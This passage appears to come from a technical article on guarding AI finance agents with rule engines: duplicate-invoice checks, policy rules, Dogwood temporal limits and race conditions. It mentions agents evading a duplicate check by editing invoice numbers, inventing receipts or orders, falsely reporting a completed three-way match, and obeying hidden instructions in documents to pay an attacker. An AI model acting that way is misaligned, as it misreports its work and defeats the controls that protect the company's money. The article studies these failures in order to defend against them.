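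Dooap, an add-on for Microsoft's Dynamics 365, detects duplicate invoices by comparing only the supplier account and invoice number, according to its help page *Duplicate Invoices*. It checks within one legal entity unless the customer asks Dooap to extend the check to all entities in the group. Without this extension, two subsidiaries can each pay the same invoice.

For an agent, it matters even more whether the check runs at all. SAP's documentation contains several reasons why it might not:

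- An administrator has to switch the check on for each supplier, and it doesn't cover documents that were in the system before that.
- The message can be a warning instead of an error. A warning informs the user but doesn't stop the posting.
- According to SAP's *BAPI/EDI/API*, the system does not check invoices that arrive through programming interfaces, which is how an agent would normally submit them. The support engineer says that a software correction adds the check, but its messages are off by default and an administrator has to set them to "error".
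- SAP's *Invoice Duplicate Check for Different Document Types* reports that the check fails if one invoice number appears under two document types.

SAP's *Duplicate Supplier Invoice via Ariba not blocked* describes a customer who entered an invoice in the ERP system and then again in Ariba, SAP's purchasing software. Both copies were accepted, although there was only one delivery and the customer had enabled the checks for duplicate invoices.

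Even when a duplicate check works, an agent may get around it. In the ERP system Acumatica, a repeated invoice number can trigger an error that forces the user to change something before saving, as forum member Laura02 (2024) explains. The easiest change is to add "-1" to the number. An agent trying to finish its task may do that, and the duplicate then passes the check.

### How duplicates differ from their originals

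Trustmi (2026), a company that sells software for detecting wrong payments, said in a press release of 5 November 2026 that its product stopped $5 billion in errors among $240 billion of customers' payments in one year. It said duplicates made up about half the value of those errors, which would be roughly 1% of the value of all the payments. Trustmi has a commercial interest in a high number, and it doesn't explain in the release how it confirmed that the payments were wrong.

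Trustmi searched one year of ERP records from a single multinational, which already had duplicate detection in its ERP system, and found about 85 probable duplicates. In 59 cases both copies went through a payment run, for about $560,000 in second payments. Trustmi's release doesn't give the number of invoices the company handled, so the error rate is unknown. Trustmi also did not establish how much money the company later recovered.

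In 61% of the 59 cases, the two invoice numbers differed, typically by an added letter, a change of format or a revision mark, so an exact comparison would miss them. The numbers must have been identical in the other 39%, about 23 cases, but the company paid those twice as well. Trustmi doesn't explain why. Possible causes are warnings that nobody acted on and invoices that arrived by an unchecked route.

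Trustmi also found that more than half of the double payments went out in the same payment run as the original, so the check has to compare the payments in a run with one another as well as with past payments. Eight in ten double payments followed the normal process of matching an invoice to a purchase order, so companies that do this matching still need a duplicate rule.

Trustmi searched for similar suppliers, amounts and invoice numbers, so the 85 probably don't include duplicates with a different amount or under another supplier account. The release also doesn't separate invoices entered by people from those entered by software, so it is little help in estimating how often agents cause duplicates.

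### Normalising invoice numbers

The easiest way to improve on an exact comparison is to clean up the invoice numbers first. A simple version converts letters to capitals and removes everything except letters and digits, so "NC-4471", "nc 4471" and "NC/4471" all become "NC4471". The engine should keep the original number for correspondence with the supplier and use the cleaned one only for comparison.

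Cleaning invoice numbers more aggressively catches more duplicates but also makes more distinct invoices look the same. Removing leading zeros turns 004471 into 4471, which is usually right. Removing all letters would turn NC-4471 and ND-4471 into the same number, although Norwood might use NC for castings and ND for repairs. Even removing only hyphens turns both 1-23 and 12-3 into 123. A company can check a supplier's past invoices to see whether cleaning would give different invoices the same number.

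Adding more fields to the business key reduces false matches but lets more duplicates through. If the key includes the amount, two different invoices with the same number no longer collide, but a duplicate passes if the agent enters the net amount once and the gross amount the next time. If the key includes the date, a duplicate passes when the agent reads 02/03 as 2 March on one copy and as 3 February on another. The key does need the year for a supplier that restarts its numbering at 1 every January. For most other suppliers, the supplier and cleaned invoice number are enough.

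A uniqueness constraint in the database can enforce such a key. In PostgreSQL, a common database, it might look like this:

```
CREATE UNIQUE INDEX one_bill_per_invoice
ON posted_bills (company, supplier, clean_number)
WHERE reversed = false;
```

The last line lets Marlow enter an invoice again after reversing a faulty posting. If two copies arrive at the same instant, the constraint also blocks one of them, while an ordinary lookup can miss the duplicate. If Marlow can't change its ERP system's database, the check can keep its own table with the same constraint, but this only covers invoices that pass through the check. The check must also delete the row if the posting fails, or the next legitimate attempt will be rejected as a duplicate.

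### Near matches

Normalisation misses duplicates whose cleaned numbers still differ. A near-match rule looks for bills that are similar to an earlier one, so it needs a definition of "similar". A common measure for text is edit distance, the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. NC4471 and NC4471R have an edit distance of 1.

Edit distance alone would cause many false blocks, because suppliers number their invoices in sequence and NC4472 is also one character away from NC4471. A sensible rule therefore also requires the same supplier, the same amount and close invoice dates. It should use the invoice date rather than the entry date, because a copy that arrives three months later still has the original invoice date.

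SAP's duplicate check can also catch copies with completely different invoice numbers, without using edit distance. In an example in SAP's *Check for Duplication of Invoice Entry*, an administrator removes the reference number and the company code from the comparison, and the system then reports two invoices with different numbers as duplicates. However, this setting also stops two genuine invoices for the same amount on the same day.

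A uniqueness constraint like the one above only tests whether values are equal, so a near-match rule has to search earlier bills. An exact or normalised match can justify a block, but a near match is less certain and should normally lead to a hold.

### Six invoices under three rules

Marlow's ledger already contains NC-4471, dated 2 March, for €18,400. It also contains the March rent of €6,500, dated 1 March, from Harbour Estates, an invented landlord that puts the lease number LEASE-12 on every invoice. The agent now submits six more bills, of which four are duplicates and two are genuine.

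The exact rule stops a bill if an earlier one has the same supplier and invoice number, character for character. The normalised rule makes the same comparison using cleaned invoice numbers. The near-match rule stops a bill if an earlier one has the same supplier and amount, the invoice dates are at most 14 days apart, and the cleaned numbers differ by at most one character.

| Bill as the agent submits it | What it really is | Exact | Normalised | Near match |
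|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwood, NC-4471, 2 March, €18,400 | Duplicate: the same PDF, attached to a reminder | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Norwood, nc 4471, 2 March, €18,400 | Duplicate: a scan of the paper copy | Misses | Stops | Stops |
| Norwood, NC-4471-R, 2 March, €18,400 | Duplicate: a copy that Norwood marked R for reminder | Misses | Misses | Stops |
| Norwood, PO-2291, 31 March, €18,400 | Duplicate: a line from Norwood's monthly statement, with the order number in the invoice field | Misses | Misses | Misses |
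| Norwood, NC-4472, 2 March, €18,400 | Genuine: a second batch of 40 housings under another order | Allows | Allows | False block |
| Harbour Estates, LEASE-12, 1 April, €6,500 | Genuine: the April rent | False block | False block | Allows |
| **Missed violations** | | **3 of 4** | **2 of 4** | **1 of 4** |
| **False blocks** | | **1 of 2** | **1 of 2** | **1 of 2** |

The counts depend entirely on which examples were chosen, so they can't be used to estimate error rates in a real company, but they do show that the rules make different mistakes. SAP's variant without the invoice number, which compares supplier, currency, amount and date, would get the same score here as the near-match rule.

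Running together, the normalised and near-match rules still let the statement line through, and they now stop both genuine bills. The remaining mistakes all occur because the text on these invoices doesn't contain enough information. The missing information is in the purchase orders, delivery records and the lease.

For goods, the engine can compare the quantity billed with the quantity delivered. Marlow has received 40 housings under PO-2291, and NC-4471 has already billed all 40, so the statement line fails. NC-4472 has its own order and delivery, which gives the clerk reviewing the hold a good reason to release it.

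Marlow could let the engine release such holds automatically, but Trustmi's finding about matched invoices is a reason for caution. If Norwood delivers 40 housings every week under one standing order, for example, a duplicate of the first invoice would match the second delivery. The engine would allow the duplicate and stop the genuine second invoice. Automatic release is safer if the invoice names a specific delivery note and the engine has no record of another invoice for that delivery.

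### Rent and other genuine repeats

Exempting Harbour Estates from the duplicate check would stop the false block on the April rent, but nothing would then stop the agent from paying that rent twice, for example if the landlord sends both an invoice and a reminder. The exemption takes a minute to set up because SAP's check has a switch for each supplier.

It is better to give the rent a business key that fits it. The obligation is one month's rent under one lease, so the key consists of the landlord, the lease and the month:

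(Harbour Estates, LEASE-12, April) → one payment of €6,500

The rule rejects a second payment for April and accepts the first payment for May. It doesn't depend on the payment dates, so if Marlow pays the March rent late, on the same day as the April rent, both payments still pass.

If the agent supplies the month, it can make the second April payment pass by labelling it May. The engine should therefore keep a schedule for each lease, with the amount and due date of every payment, and allow a payment only if it matches an open line that is due soon. Each payment then closes one line. When the rent goes up, someone has to update the schedule, or the engine will stop the first payment at the new rate.

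The same method works for insurance premiums, loan repayments and fixed-price software subscriptions. Electricity bills are harder because the amount changes every month. The engine can still allow only one bill per meter and billing period, and hold any bill whose period overlaps an earlier one. This also holds a utility's corrected bill, which a clerk should look at anyway because it replaces the earlier bill and Marlow shouldn't pay both.

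Some repeat purchases follow no schedule. Marlow might order the same €90 box of gloves from the same shop twice in one week, and the shop's receipts might have no numbers. The fields on the receipts then can't reliably show whether the second is a new purchase or a copy of the first. Marlow can hold every such match for a clerk to check, or allow small ones and accept that it will sometimes pay twice for the same €90 purchase.

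## Turning payment and accounting policy into rules

"Pay each invoice once" is a single sentence of a payment policy, and enforcing it already takes several rules. The rest of the policy needs the same treatment. Suppose Marlow's whole policy fits on one page:

1. Every ledger entry must balance.
2. The agent may not release a payment above €50,000.
3. Pay only approved suppliers, and only into the bank account on the supplier's file.
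4. Post entries only in an open accounting period.
5. Accept an invoice for goods only if the order, the delivery and the invoice agree. The price may be up to 2% above the order.
6. A manager must approve any payment above €10,000.
7. Payments to one supplier may not exceed €60,000 in a calendar month.
8. Nobody may both create a supplier and pay it.
9. Pay each invoice once.
10. Reimburse travel and entertainment expenses if they are reasonable.

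The sentences differ in the facts a rule engine needs to decide them.

| What a decision requires | Sentences | What the engine reads |
|---|---|---|
| The operation alone | 1, 2 | Amounts and ledger lines in the request |
| Other records | 3, 4, 5 | Supplier file, list of open periods, orders, deliveries, bills |
| History | 6, 7, 8, 9 | Who approved, created or paid what, and when |
| Judgement | 10 | No field contains the answer |

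Rules for sentences 1 and 2 can run anywhere, even in a gateway that can't read the ERP system. Whether a rule needs records or history depends on how a company keeps its books. If Marlow's ERP system stores an approval as a ticked box on the invoice, the engine can read the box but can't determine who ticked it or whether the amount changed afterwards. An approval entry with a name, a time, an invoice number and an amount lets the engine check both.

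The sentences also leave some questions open, such as whether the €10,000 in sentence 6 is before or after tax, and whether the month in sentence 7 depends on the invoice date or the payment date. The finance manager should settle these questions rather than the programmer, because the answers are policy decisions. They can greatly change how many actions count as violations. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested a small language model as a customer-service agent for a simulated airline, where the customer must confirm changes. The agent broke policy in 66.3% of its changes if every change needs its own confirmation, but 36.8% if one "yes" can cover several announced changes.

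### One rule of each kind

The rule for sentence 1 needs nothing except the operation:

```
rule balanced_entry, for post_entry:
    if total(debits) ≠ total(credits):
        block "debits and credits differ"
```

The engine adds up the lines itself. It should calculate in whole cents, because floating-point arithmetic can make totals that should be equal differ slightly.

Sentence 5 describes what accountants call a three-way match, the comparison of an order, a receipt and an invoice. It needs records from the purchasing and warehouse parts of the ERP system:

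```
rule three_way_match, for post_bill:
    for each line of the bill:
        order = the purchase order line it refers to
        if order is missing or belongs to another supplier:
            block "no matching order"
        open = quantity received − quantity on earlier bills
        if line.quantity > open:
            hold "billed for more than has arrived"
        if line.price > order.price × 1.02:
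            hold "price above tolerance"
```

Norwood's housings cost €460 each on the order, so the rule accepts up to €469.20. A bill at €469 passes and costs Marlow €360 more than the order price, while a bill at €475 waits for a clerk. A percentage alone is too generous for large orders, because 2% of a €900,000 machine is €18,000. Marlow could accept a difference of up to 2% or €500 per bill, whichever is less. It should also add up the accepted differences for each supplier, since a supplier who learns the tolerance can charge 1.9% too much every time.

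Sentence 8 needs history, and it makes separation of duties a rule:

```
rule creator_may_not_pay, for release_payment:
    setters = whoever created the supplier or changed its bank account
    payers  = whoever submitted or requested this payment
    if setters is empty:
        hold "no record of who created this supplier"
    if setters and payers have anyone in common:
        block "same party set up and pays this supplier"
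```

The rule has to count people as well as user accounts. If a clerk tells the agent to create a supplier and later pays that supplier from her own account, the account names differ even though she controlled both steps. The ERP system should therefore store who gave the instruction along with the agent's account. If Marlow runs one agent under two accounts, or two copies of the same agent, the rule should also treat them as one party.

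The test for an empty list covers suppliers that Marlow imported from an older system without a creator's name. Without this test, the engine would find no overlap and allow the payment. Yu and colleagues explain that a prohibition ("block if X") lets an operation through when the fact about X is missing, whereas a precondition ("block unless X") stops it, so they designed their compiler to favor preconditions for approvals. For sentence 6, "hold unless an approval exists" is safer than "block if a manager has refused".

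### Where the facts come from

Most rules compare something the agent submitted with something it didn't write. If both sides of the comparison come from the agent, the rule only tests whether the agent is consistent.

| Fact | Reliable source | Unreliable source |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and payee | The instruction that will go to the bank | A summary the agent sends with it |
| Correct bank account | The supplier file | The invoice or an email |
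| Who is asking | The login | A name in the message |
| Approval | An entry made under the manager's login | An argument such as `approved: true` |
| Today's date | The server's clock | A date argument |
| Delivery | An entry by the warehouse | The agent's statement that the goods arrived |

The first row comes from *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a proposal for cryptocurrency payments. Its policy program reads the recipient and value from the transaction it is about to sign and ignores any values the agent declares separately. If the program can't parse the transaction, a person has to review it.

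An agent can make a false claim without anyone deceiving it. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a simulated agent that checks a consultant's $45,000 invoice under instructions that require a three-way match between invoice, order and receipt. The agent looks up the order, finds the same amount and concludes that the match succeeded, although it never looked for a receipt. A rule that accepted "match: passed" from this agent would allow the payment.

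NOMOS, a system built by Yu and colleagues, uses facts only from tool call results and the user's own messages. Yu and colleagues tested it on a simulated banking agent that read documents with hidden instructions to send money to an attacker. In one version, the hidden text also claimed that the account holder had approved the payment and knew the payee. These attacks succeeded in 34.7% of 144 cases without the rules and in none with them. In seven cases, however, the agent paid someone else already in the transaction history, which the rules permitted. Yu and colleagues wrote both the attack and the banking policy, and the attack made claims in text but did not try to change any records.

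A company also needs to be careful about accepting the user's messages as facts. A clerk at Marlow can confirm that she wants a payment made, but her confirmation doesn't replace the manager's approval.

### When the agent wrote the record

A record in the ERP system is not an independent check on the agent that entered it. An agent that records a delivery can make its own three-way match pass, as GLM-5.1's invented receipts would have done. The problem is less obvious with bills. The agent types in the bill after reading Norwood's PDF, so the engine compares the order with the agent's reading of the invoice. Suppose Norwood charged for 38 housings, but the agent took the quantity of 40 from the order because the scan was hard to read. The match succeeds, as it would for any bill filled in from the order, and Marlow pays €920 too much.

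Purchase orders have the same weakness. If the agent is allowed to create them, it can respond to an invoice that has no order by creating one that matches its price and quantity. It may do this in good faith, because it received an error message that an order was missing.

Marlow can defend itself in several ways:

- Take away the agent's right to write deliveries, orders, approvals and supplier files. This is the simplest solution if the agent only handles invoices.
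- Make the rule read who wrote the record and when. The match could count only deliveries from warehouse accounts and only orders that are older than the invoice.
- Get the same fact from a second source. If Norwood sends an electronic invoice with structured fields, the engine can compare the bill with those fields directly.

The second defence fails if the agent can change related data that the rule relies on. For example, the quantity delivered depends on the unit of measure, so an agent that changes the unit from "piece" to "box of 10" makes a delivery of four housings count as 40 without changing the delivery record.

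### How rules combine

Several rules usually apply to one payment, and they may disagree. In Cedar, a matching forbid rule overrides every permit rule. Marlow's engine has three outcomes, so the natural equivalent is to apply the strictest result, with block overriding hold and hold overriding allow. If NC-4471 lacks an approval and names the wrong bank account, the approval rule returns hold, the account rule returns block, and the engine blocks the payment. The engine should still evaluate all the rules and report every reason, or the agent will correct one fault and then be stopped by the next.

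Wang chose the opposite logic for AESP, which permits a payment if it meets all the conditions of any one policy. Each policy contains up to eight conditions: amount, time of day, payee, blockchain, transaction method, whether it is a first payment, remaining balance and budget. If no policy permits the payment, a person reviews it.

The two approaches give different results for the following payment. Marlow gives its agent a castings policy, which permits payments of up to €20,000 to Norwood and two other foundries. For the end of the quarter, it adds a temporary policy that permits payments of up to €25,000 to any payee until 3 April. On 31 March, workers find cracks in some of Norwood's housings, and the finance manager wants to stop paying Norwood. On 1 April, the agent submits a payment of €18,400 for NC-4471.

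| | Any policy permits (AESP) | Forbid overrides permit |
|---|---|---|
| What the manager does | Takes Norwood off the castings list | Adds "forbid payments to Norwood" |
| Castings policy | Fails because Norwood isn't on the list | Permits |
| Temporary policy | Permits | Permits |
| New forbid rule | Not available | Forbids |
| Result | Marlow pays €18,400 | The engine blocks the payment |

With AESP, the manager would have to find and edit every policy that covers Norwood, including those that don't mention it, or freeze the agent completely. Wang acknowledges that the most permissive matching policy decides the outcome, and says whoever issues the policies is responsible for not making them too broad. AESP requires a fingerprint or face scan for changes such as raising a budget or removing all payee restrictions.

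The any-policy logic is convenient for separate spending permissions, such as one budget per supplier, because a new permission never interferes with an old one. The sentences of a payment policy, however, apply together, so a payment that satisfies sentence 3 must still comply with sentence 6. To get the same result in AESP, Marlow would have to repeat its company-wide conditions in every policy. Wang's target, which is a hypothesis for a planned evaluation, is to block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions while stopping or escalating at most 5% of legitimate ones.

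Forbid rules also have a drawback, because a permit rule can't create an exception to them. Any exception has to be written into the forbid rule itself. If Marlow forbids weekend payments and a tax payment is due on a Sunday, Marlow has to write the rule as "forbid weekend payments unless the payee is the tax office".

### Rules about history in Dogwood

Dogwood, the Cedar extension that AWS published as open source in the summer of 2026, adds conditions about earlier events. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, the interpreter first evaluates such a condition against a log of the agent's calls and passes the answer to Cedar, which then decides as usual. AWS's *Temporal policies* lists four operators:

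| Operator | What it tests | Possible use at Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| `formerly within` | A matching event occurred in the time window | The agent looked up this bank account in the last hour |
| `since within` | A condition has held since a certain event | No payment has gone out since the last approval |
| `count` | How many events match | At most three payments in five minutes |
| `sum` | The total of a field over matching events | Payments to one supplier stay within €60,000 |

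The log contains a request event for each call the engine allowed, a response event when the tool succeeds, and an error event when the engine denies the call or the tool fails. A spending limit should add up payments from request events, because when the agent sends several payments at once, the response events arrive too late for the limit to count them.

A spending limit for Marlow, adapted from an example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* with invented names, could look like this:

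```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Finance___pay_supplier",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"finance"
)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
    (sum paid for (paid: Long), (moment: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h
        (AgentCore::Action::"Finance___pay_supplier"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.supplier: context.input.supplier,
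          input.amount: paid } && tp(moment)))) == spent
    && spent > 60000
};
```

The rule adds up all payment requests for the same supplier from the last 24 hours, including the current one, and forbids the payment if the total exceeds 60,000. The variable `moment` stands for the time of each request, so two payments of the same amount count separately. A separate permit rule is needed to allow payments.

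Assume that a manager has approved each of these payments to Norwood, and that session A stays open overnight:

| Time | Session | Payment | Total in the rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | A | €30,000 | €30,000 | Allow |
| Monday 11:00 | A | €25,000 | €55,000 | Allow |
| Monday 12:00 | A | €10,000 | €65,000 | Deny |
| Monday 12:05 | B | €10,000 | €10,000 | Allow |
| Tuesday 11:30 | A | €40,000 | €40,000 | Allow |

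Norwood has received €105,000 in two days, although the rule worked as written. The fourth payment passed because Dogwood's history covers only one session. The caller supplies the session ID, and a new ID starts with an empty history. AWS warns that such limits don't stop a determined caller. The fifth payment passed because the window is at most 24 hours, and Monday's payments were no longer in it.

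Dividing the monthly cap by the number of days doesn't help, because it would give about €1,935 a day in March and NC-4471 alone is more than nine times that. Even with a longer window, Dogwood's log wouldn't contain payments that employees make in the ERP system, and adding or changing a temporal rule would still end the open sessions and lose their totals. InfoQ reports that AWS plans calendar-based windows, but a monthly one would still need a history that spans sessions.

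The monthly cap therefore has to use the company's payment records:

```
rule monthly_cap, for release_payment:
    spent = all payments to this supplier this calendar month,
            sent or waiting to be sent, by any user
    if spent + payment.amount > €60,000:
        hold "monthly limit for this supplier"
```

The engine also has to reserve the amount as it decides, so two simultaneous payments can't both use the same remaining budget. AESP keeps daily, weekly and monthly spending totals in storage that the agent can't write to.

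Dogwood is better suited to rules about a single task. One of AWS's examples permits a transfer only to an account that the agent looked up within the last hour, which prevents transfers to an account number the agent invented. But the rule permits a transfer to any account looked up in that hour, so Marlow would also have to require that the lookup was for the supplier it is paying. A manager's approval in the ERP system isn't in the log, so the agent would first have to call a function that reads the approval record.

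AWS also allows at most 25 temporal policies per engine and three temporal operators per policy. According to InfoQ, Cedar's formal analysis tools don't work on temporal conditions, and AWS intends the published interpreter for experiments only. Companies can run Dogwood in production through AWS's AgentCore service.

### Sentences that need judgement

Sentence 10 can't become a rule as written, because no record has a field for "reasonable". Marlow can make part of it checkable by setting limits, for instance €180 for a hotel night and €60 per person for a dinner. The engine then allows claims below these limits and holds the rest for a manager. Sentence 3 also relies on a judgment made in advance. Someone decided that Norwood was a suitable supplier and recorded the decision, and the rule checks only that record.

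Other policy sentences depend on what was said in a conversation. *PolicyGuard* (2026) generates checklists for customer-service agents and separates requirements that can be checked by looking up data from those about what the customer said, such as whether the customer confirmed after seeing the full summary. Most of its requirements for an airline concern the conversation. The proportion is probably smaller in accounts payable, because companies record orders, deliveries and approvals so that they can check payments against them.

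A company can combine rules with a model for such cases. *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses ordinary code to test dates, amounts and counts in the records, and a separate model to answer yes-or-no questions about the conversation. The check treats an answer as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of at most 5%. On 50 simulated airline tasks, the share that agents solved in all three runs rose for four of six agents and fell for two. After the check rejects two attempts, it lets the agent's next attempt through unchecked, which is a serious drawback for payments. A company that adopts this approach should hold that attempt instead.

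### Translating written policy automatically

A language model can also draft the rules. Yu and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. An ordinary program splits the policy document into clauses.
2. A language model assigns each clause a condition from a fixed list and the tools to which it applies. It does this five times, and the compiler keeps the assignments that win a majority vote.
3. Another program tests each proposed rule for defects and repairs or rejects it.
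4. The compiler writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

For example, the clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a prohibition with the condition `cabin_is_basic_economy` on the tool that changes flights. People write the fixed list of conditions and the code that evaluates each one in advance. The study used 34 conditions for its three customer-service domains.

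The third step is necessary because many of the model's drafts can't work. A shop's policy required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else, and the model wrote a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it. No conversation could have got past that step. Other draft rules used an argument their tool doesn't have, or required a customer's approval before the agent could check a flight's status. The program found such defects in 29 of 79 drafts for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. After it also removed duplicates and drafts that lost the vote, ten airline rules and five shop rules remained. In a separate run without the defect tests, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could never have worked.

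These tests check a rule against the list of tools, not the meaning of the policy. In a telephone company's policy, the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, the opposite of what the company wanted. The rule passed all the structural tests. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule on records of earlier conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

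With the compiled rules, policy violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of executed changes for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The agent and the compiler both used the small model gemma-4-26B. Part of the airline's improvement came from the agent making fewer changes, 116 with the rules compared with 353 without them. The compiler produced drafts from only 8 of the 12 sections of the shop's policy, and 21 of the shop's 40 remaining violations broke two clauses that no rule covered. The basic economy rule was slightly too broad and blocked cabin upgrades that the policy permits.

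Yu and colleagues compared this approach on the airline tasks with hand-written rules and with their own version of PolicyGuard, in which a language model reviews every change:

| Check | Model calls by the check in 250 runs | Average time per run | Solved per attempt | Solved in all five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.1 s | 39.2% | 20.0% |
| 16 hand-written rules | 0 | Not reported | 42.8% | 28.0% |
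| 10 compiled rules | 0 | 21.3 s | 47.6% | 32.0% |
| Model-based verifier | 347 | 37.1 s | 47.2% | 38.0% |

The differences in success rate between the compiled rules and the verifier are small enough to be due to chance, but the verifier clearly made the runs longer, by 74%. Compiling the rules took 40 model calls on the researchers' own hardware, not counting the work of writing the 34 conditions. The verifier's success also depends on its model, and its rate of success in all five attempts fell to 16.0% with a small local model.

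Other projects test the translation with a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas or proves that none exist. Marlow could use a solver to search for a payment above the €10,000 limit that the rules allow without an approval. If a programmer wrote the approval rule only for euros, the solver might return a payment of $50,000. *AutoCedar* (2026) uses a similar method to write Cedar rules. It first derives a formal target from reviewed documents. A language model then drafts the policy, and Cedar's analysis tools return each error, with a counterexample if there is one, until the policy meets the target. The final policy was equivalent to the known correct one in 89.0% of 200 cases, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

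*MANTRA* (2026) uses the solver Z3 for rules about the order of tool calls, such as checking inventory before assigning a warehouse worker to an order. If a rule contradicts a formal description of how the tools behave, Z3 can return a sequence of calls that shows the conflict. MANTRA uses this method to build tests for agents, not to control live operations.

A solver can prove that a rule matches a formal target, but someone still has to check that the target matches the policy. AutoCedar's process includes this kind of proof, yet the policy still differed from the correct one in the remaining 11% of cases. For a one-page payment policy, writing the rules by hand and using a solver to look for gaps is probably less work than building a compiler.

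### Correct execution of an outdated rule

The $45,000 invoice in the example by Zhao and colleagues also shows how a rule can become wrong when company policy changes and the rule is not updated. The agent's instructions dated from January 2024 and required procurement review only for professional services above $50,000. In October 2024, the company lowered the threshold to $25,000 but did not update the instructions. The agent followed the old instructions, and all its tool calls succeeded. It told the clerk that the invoice could go to the accounts payable manager for approval. The clerk made the payment, and the internal auditors objected.

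The outdated text in this invented case was in the agent's instructions, but a rule engine with the condition `amount > 50000` would make the same mistake on every invoice between $25,000 and $50,000. Its log would show that each one had passed. Tests that used the old threshold wouldn't catch the mistake either.

The records contained signs of the problem. The supplier's file required procurement to review its invoices, and the order showed that the review was still pending. A rule that held any payment with a pending review would have stopped this one regardless of the threshold. The annual review of the instructions was too slow because it was due in January 2025, three months after the policy changed, so a policy change has to trigger an update to the rule.

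To make this possible, Marlow should keep each threshold in one table that all the rules read, and record with each rule where it came from:

```
rule:            manager_approval, version 3
policy sentence: "A manager must approve any payment above €10,000."
owner:           finance manager
written by:      ERP developer
checked by:      financial controller
valid from:      1 January 2026, by payment date
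```

The finance manager owns the rule because she is responsible for the policy, and she can approve the wording and a few worked examples without reading code. A developer writes the rule, and a second person in finance compares it with the policy sentence. The agent may suggest a change, but it must not have write access to the rules or the table of thresholds. Marlow could also use AESP's distinction between looser and stricter changes, requiring two signatures to raise a limit but letting the finance manager lower one immediately.

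*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026) recommends preserving the rule and configuration versions needed to reproduce a result. For Marlow, the log entry for NC-4471 therefore names version 3 of the approval rule and the facts the rule used. An auditor can then tell whether the engine misapplied the rule or applied the wrong one.

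The last line of the record specifies which version applies to operations that start before a change and finish after it. In the consulting case, the new policy took effect on 1 October and covered "engagements" above $25,000. If the company had ordered the work in September and received the invoice in December, it would be unclear from the policy's wording whether procurement had to review it. The engine needs one date to compare, so the policy's owner has to choose the order, invoice or payment date before the new version goes live.

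## Keeping the check valid until the operation commits

Even a current, correctly written rule can let a forbidden payment through, because the facts it depends on can change between the engine's decision and the commit. Suppose Marlow's maintenance department may spend €10,000 a month and has already spent €9,000. Two agents each try to pay €1,000, one from Marlow's main bank account and the other from an account for site expenses. The budget can cover either payment but not both.

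| Time | Agent A's payment | Agent B's payment | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.0 | The engine reads €9,000 and allows it | | €9,000 |
| 10:00:00.1 | | The engine reads €9,000 and allows it | €9,000 |
| 10:00:00.2 | Commits | | €10,000 |
| 10:00:00.3 | | Commits | €11,000 |

Both decisions were correct when the engine made them, but the department has overspent by €1,000. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this failure stale authorization, which means that an operation commits on an allow decision after the facts behind that decision have changed. The policy state is the changing facts that rules depend on, such as the budget already spent or the approvals in force. A database may not detect the conflict, because the payments come out of different bank accounts and conflict only through the budget.

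Among automated checks, the gap between checking and committing is widest when the agent does its own checking. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 simulated tasks in banking, travel and office software, and found that in 56 of them an early call reads something that a later call relies on. In the messaging tasks, an agent built on GPT-4o, an older model, took an average of 1.7 seconds between the two calls. Combining them into one tool reduced this to 0.07 seconds. Rewriting the prompts to discourage vulnerable plans only reduced the number of tasks with such a plan from 55 to 53. A rule engine that runs just before the write also leaves a short gap, but if a person has to approve a payment, the gap can last for days.

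### What counts as a correct result

Marlow could avoid the problem by handling one payment at a time, but that would be slow. Peng and Wu's standard, policy-state serializability, lets operations overlap as long as the result could have come from handling them one at a time. More exactly, it must be possible to put all finished operations in an order in which each decision follows from the facts just before it:

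```
decision(i) = rules(request(i), facts the rules read in state(i))

state(i+1) = state(i) with operation i carried out,  if decision(i) is allow
state(i+1) = state(i),                               if decision(i) is deny
```

The sequence must produce the same final policy state and effects as the real run. It must also keep the real-time order, so if A's payment finished before B's began, A's comes first. Otherwise a company could justify B's payment by pretending that A's hadn't happened yet.

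In the maintenance example, if A goes first, the engine allows A at €9,000 and has to deny B at €10,000. If B goes first, the engine has to deny A. Neither order allows both, so a result that allows both fails the standard. The standard doesn't determine which agent should get the money or guarantee that a payment waiting for approval will ever go out.

### Five ways to close the gap

The examples below use PostgreSQL and a table called `budgets` with one row per department.

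A conditional write repeats the rule inside the command that changes the record:

```
BEGIN;
UPDATE budgets
SET spent = spent + 1000
WHERE department = 'maintenance'
  AND spent + 1000 <= monthly_limit;
-- continue only if this changed one row
INSERT INTO payments (id, department, amount)
VALUES ('P-0902', 'maintenance', 1000);
COMMIT;
```

If A and B run this at the same moment, B's update waits for A's transaction to finish. According to the PostgreSQL manual, the database then tests the `WHERE` condition again on the updated row. It now finds €10,000 spent, so B's update changes nothing. SQL doesn't treat an update of zero rows as an error, so the program has to check the row count. Otherwise, it will record B's payment anyway.

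A version check compares a number that goes up with every change to the row:

```
UPDATE budgets
SET spent = 10000, version = 18
WHERE department = 'maintenance' AND version = 17;
```

A version check suits a rule engine that runs as a separate program, because nobody has to translate the rule into SQL. The engine reads the row at version 17, applies the rule, and writes only if the row is still at version 17. However, the check covers only that row. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes an agent that acts on an approval it saw earlier. The item to deliver hasn't changed, so the version check passes even though the delivery now violates the owner's policy.

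In a serializable transaction, the database itself looks for conflicts:

```
BEGIN ISOLATION LEVEL SERIALIZABLE;
SELECT sum(amount) FROM payments
WHERE department = 'maintenance' AND month = '2026-04';
-- apply the rule to the sum
INSERT INTO payments (id, department, amount, month)
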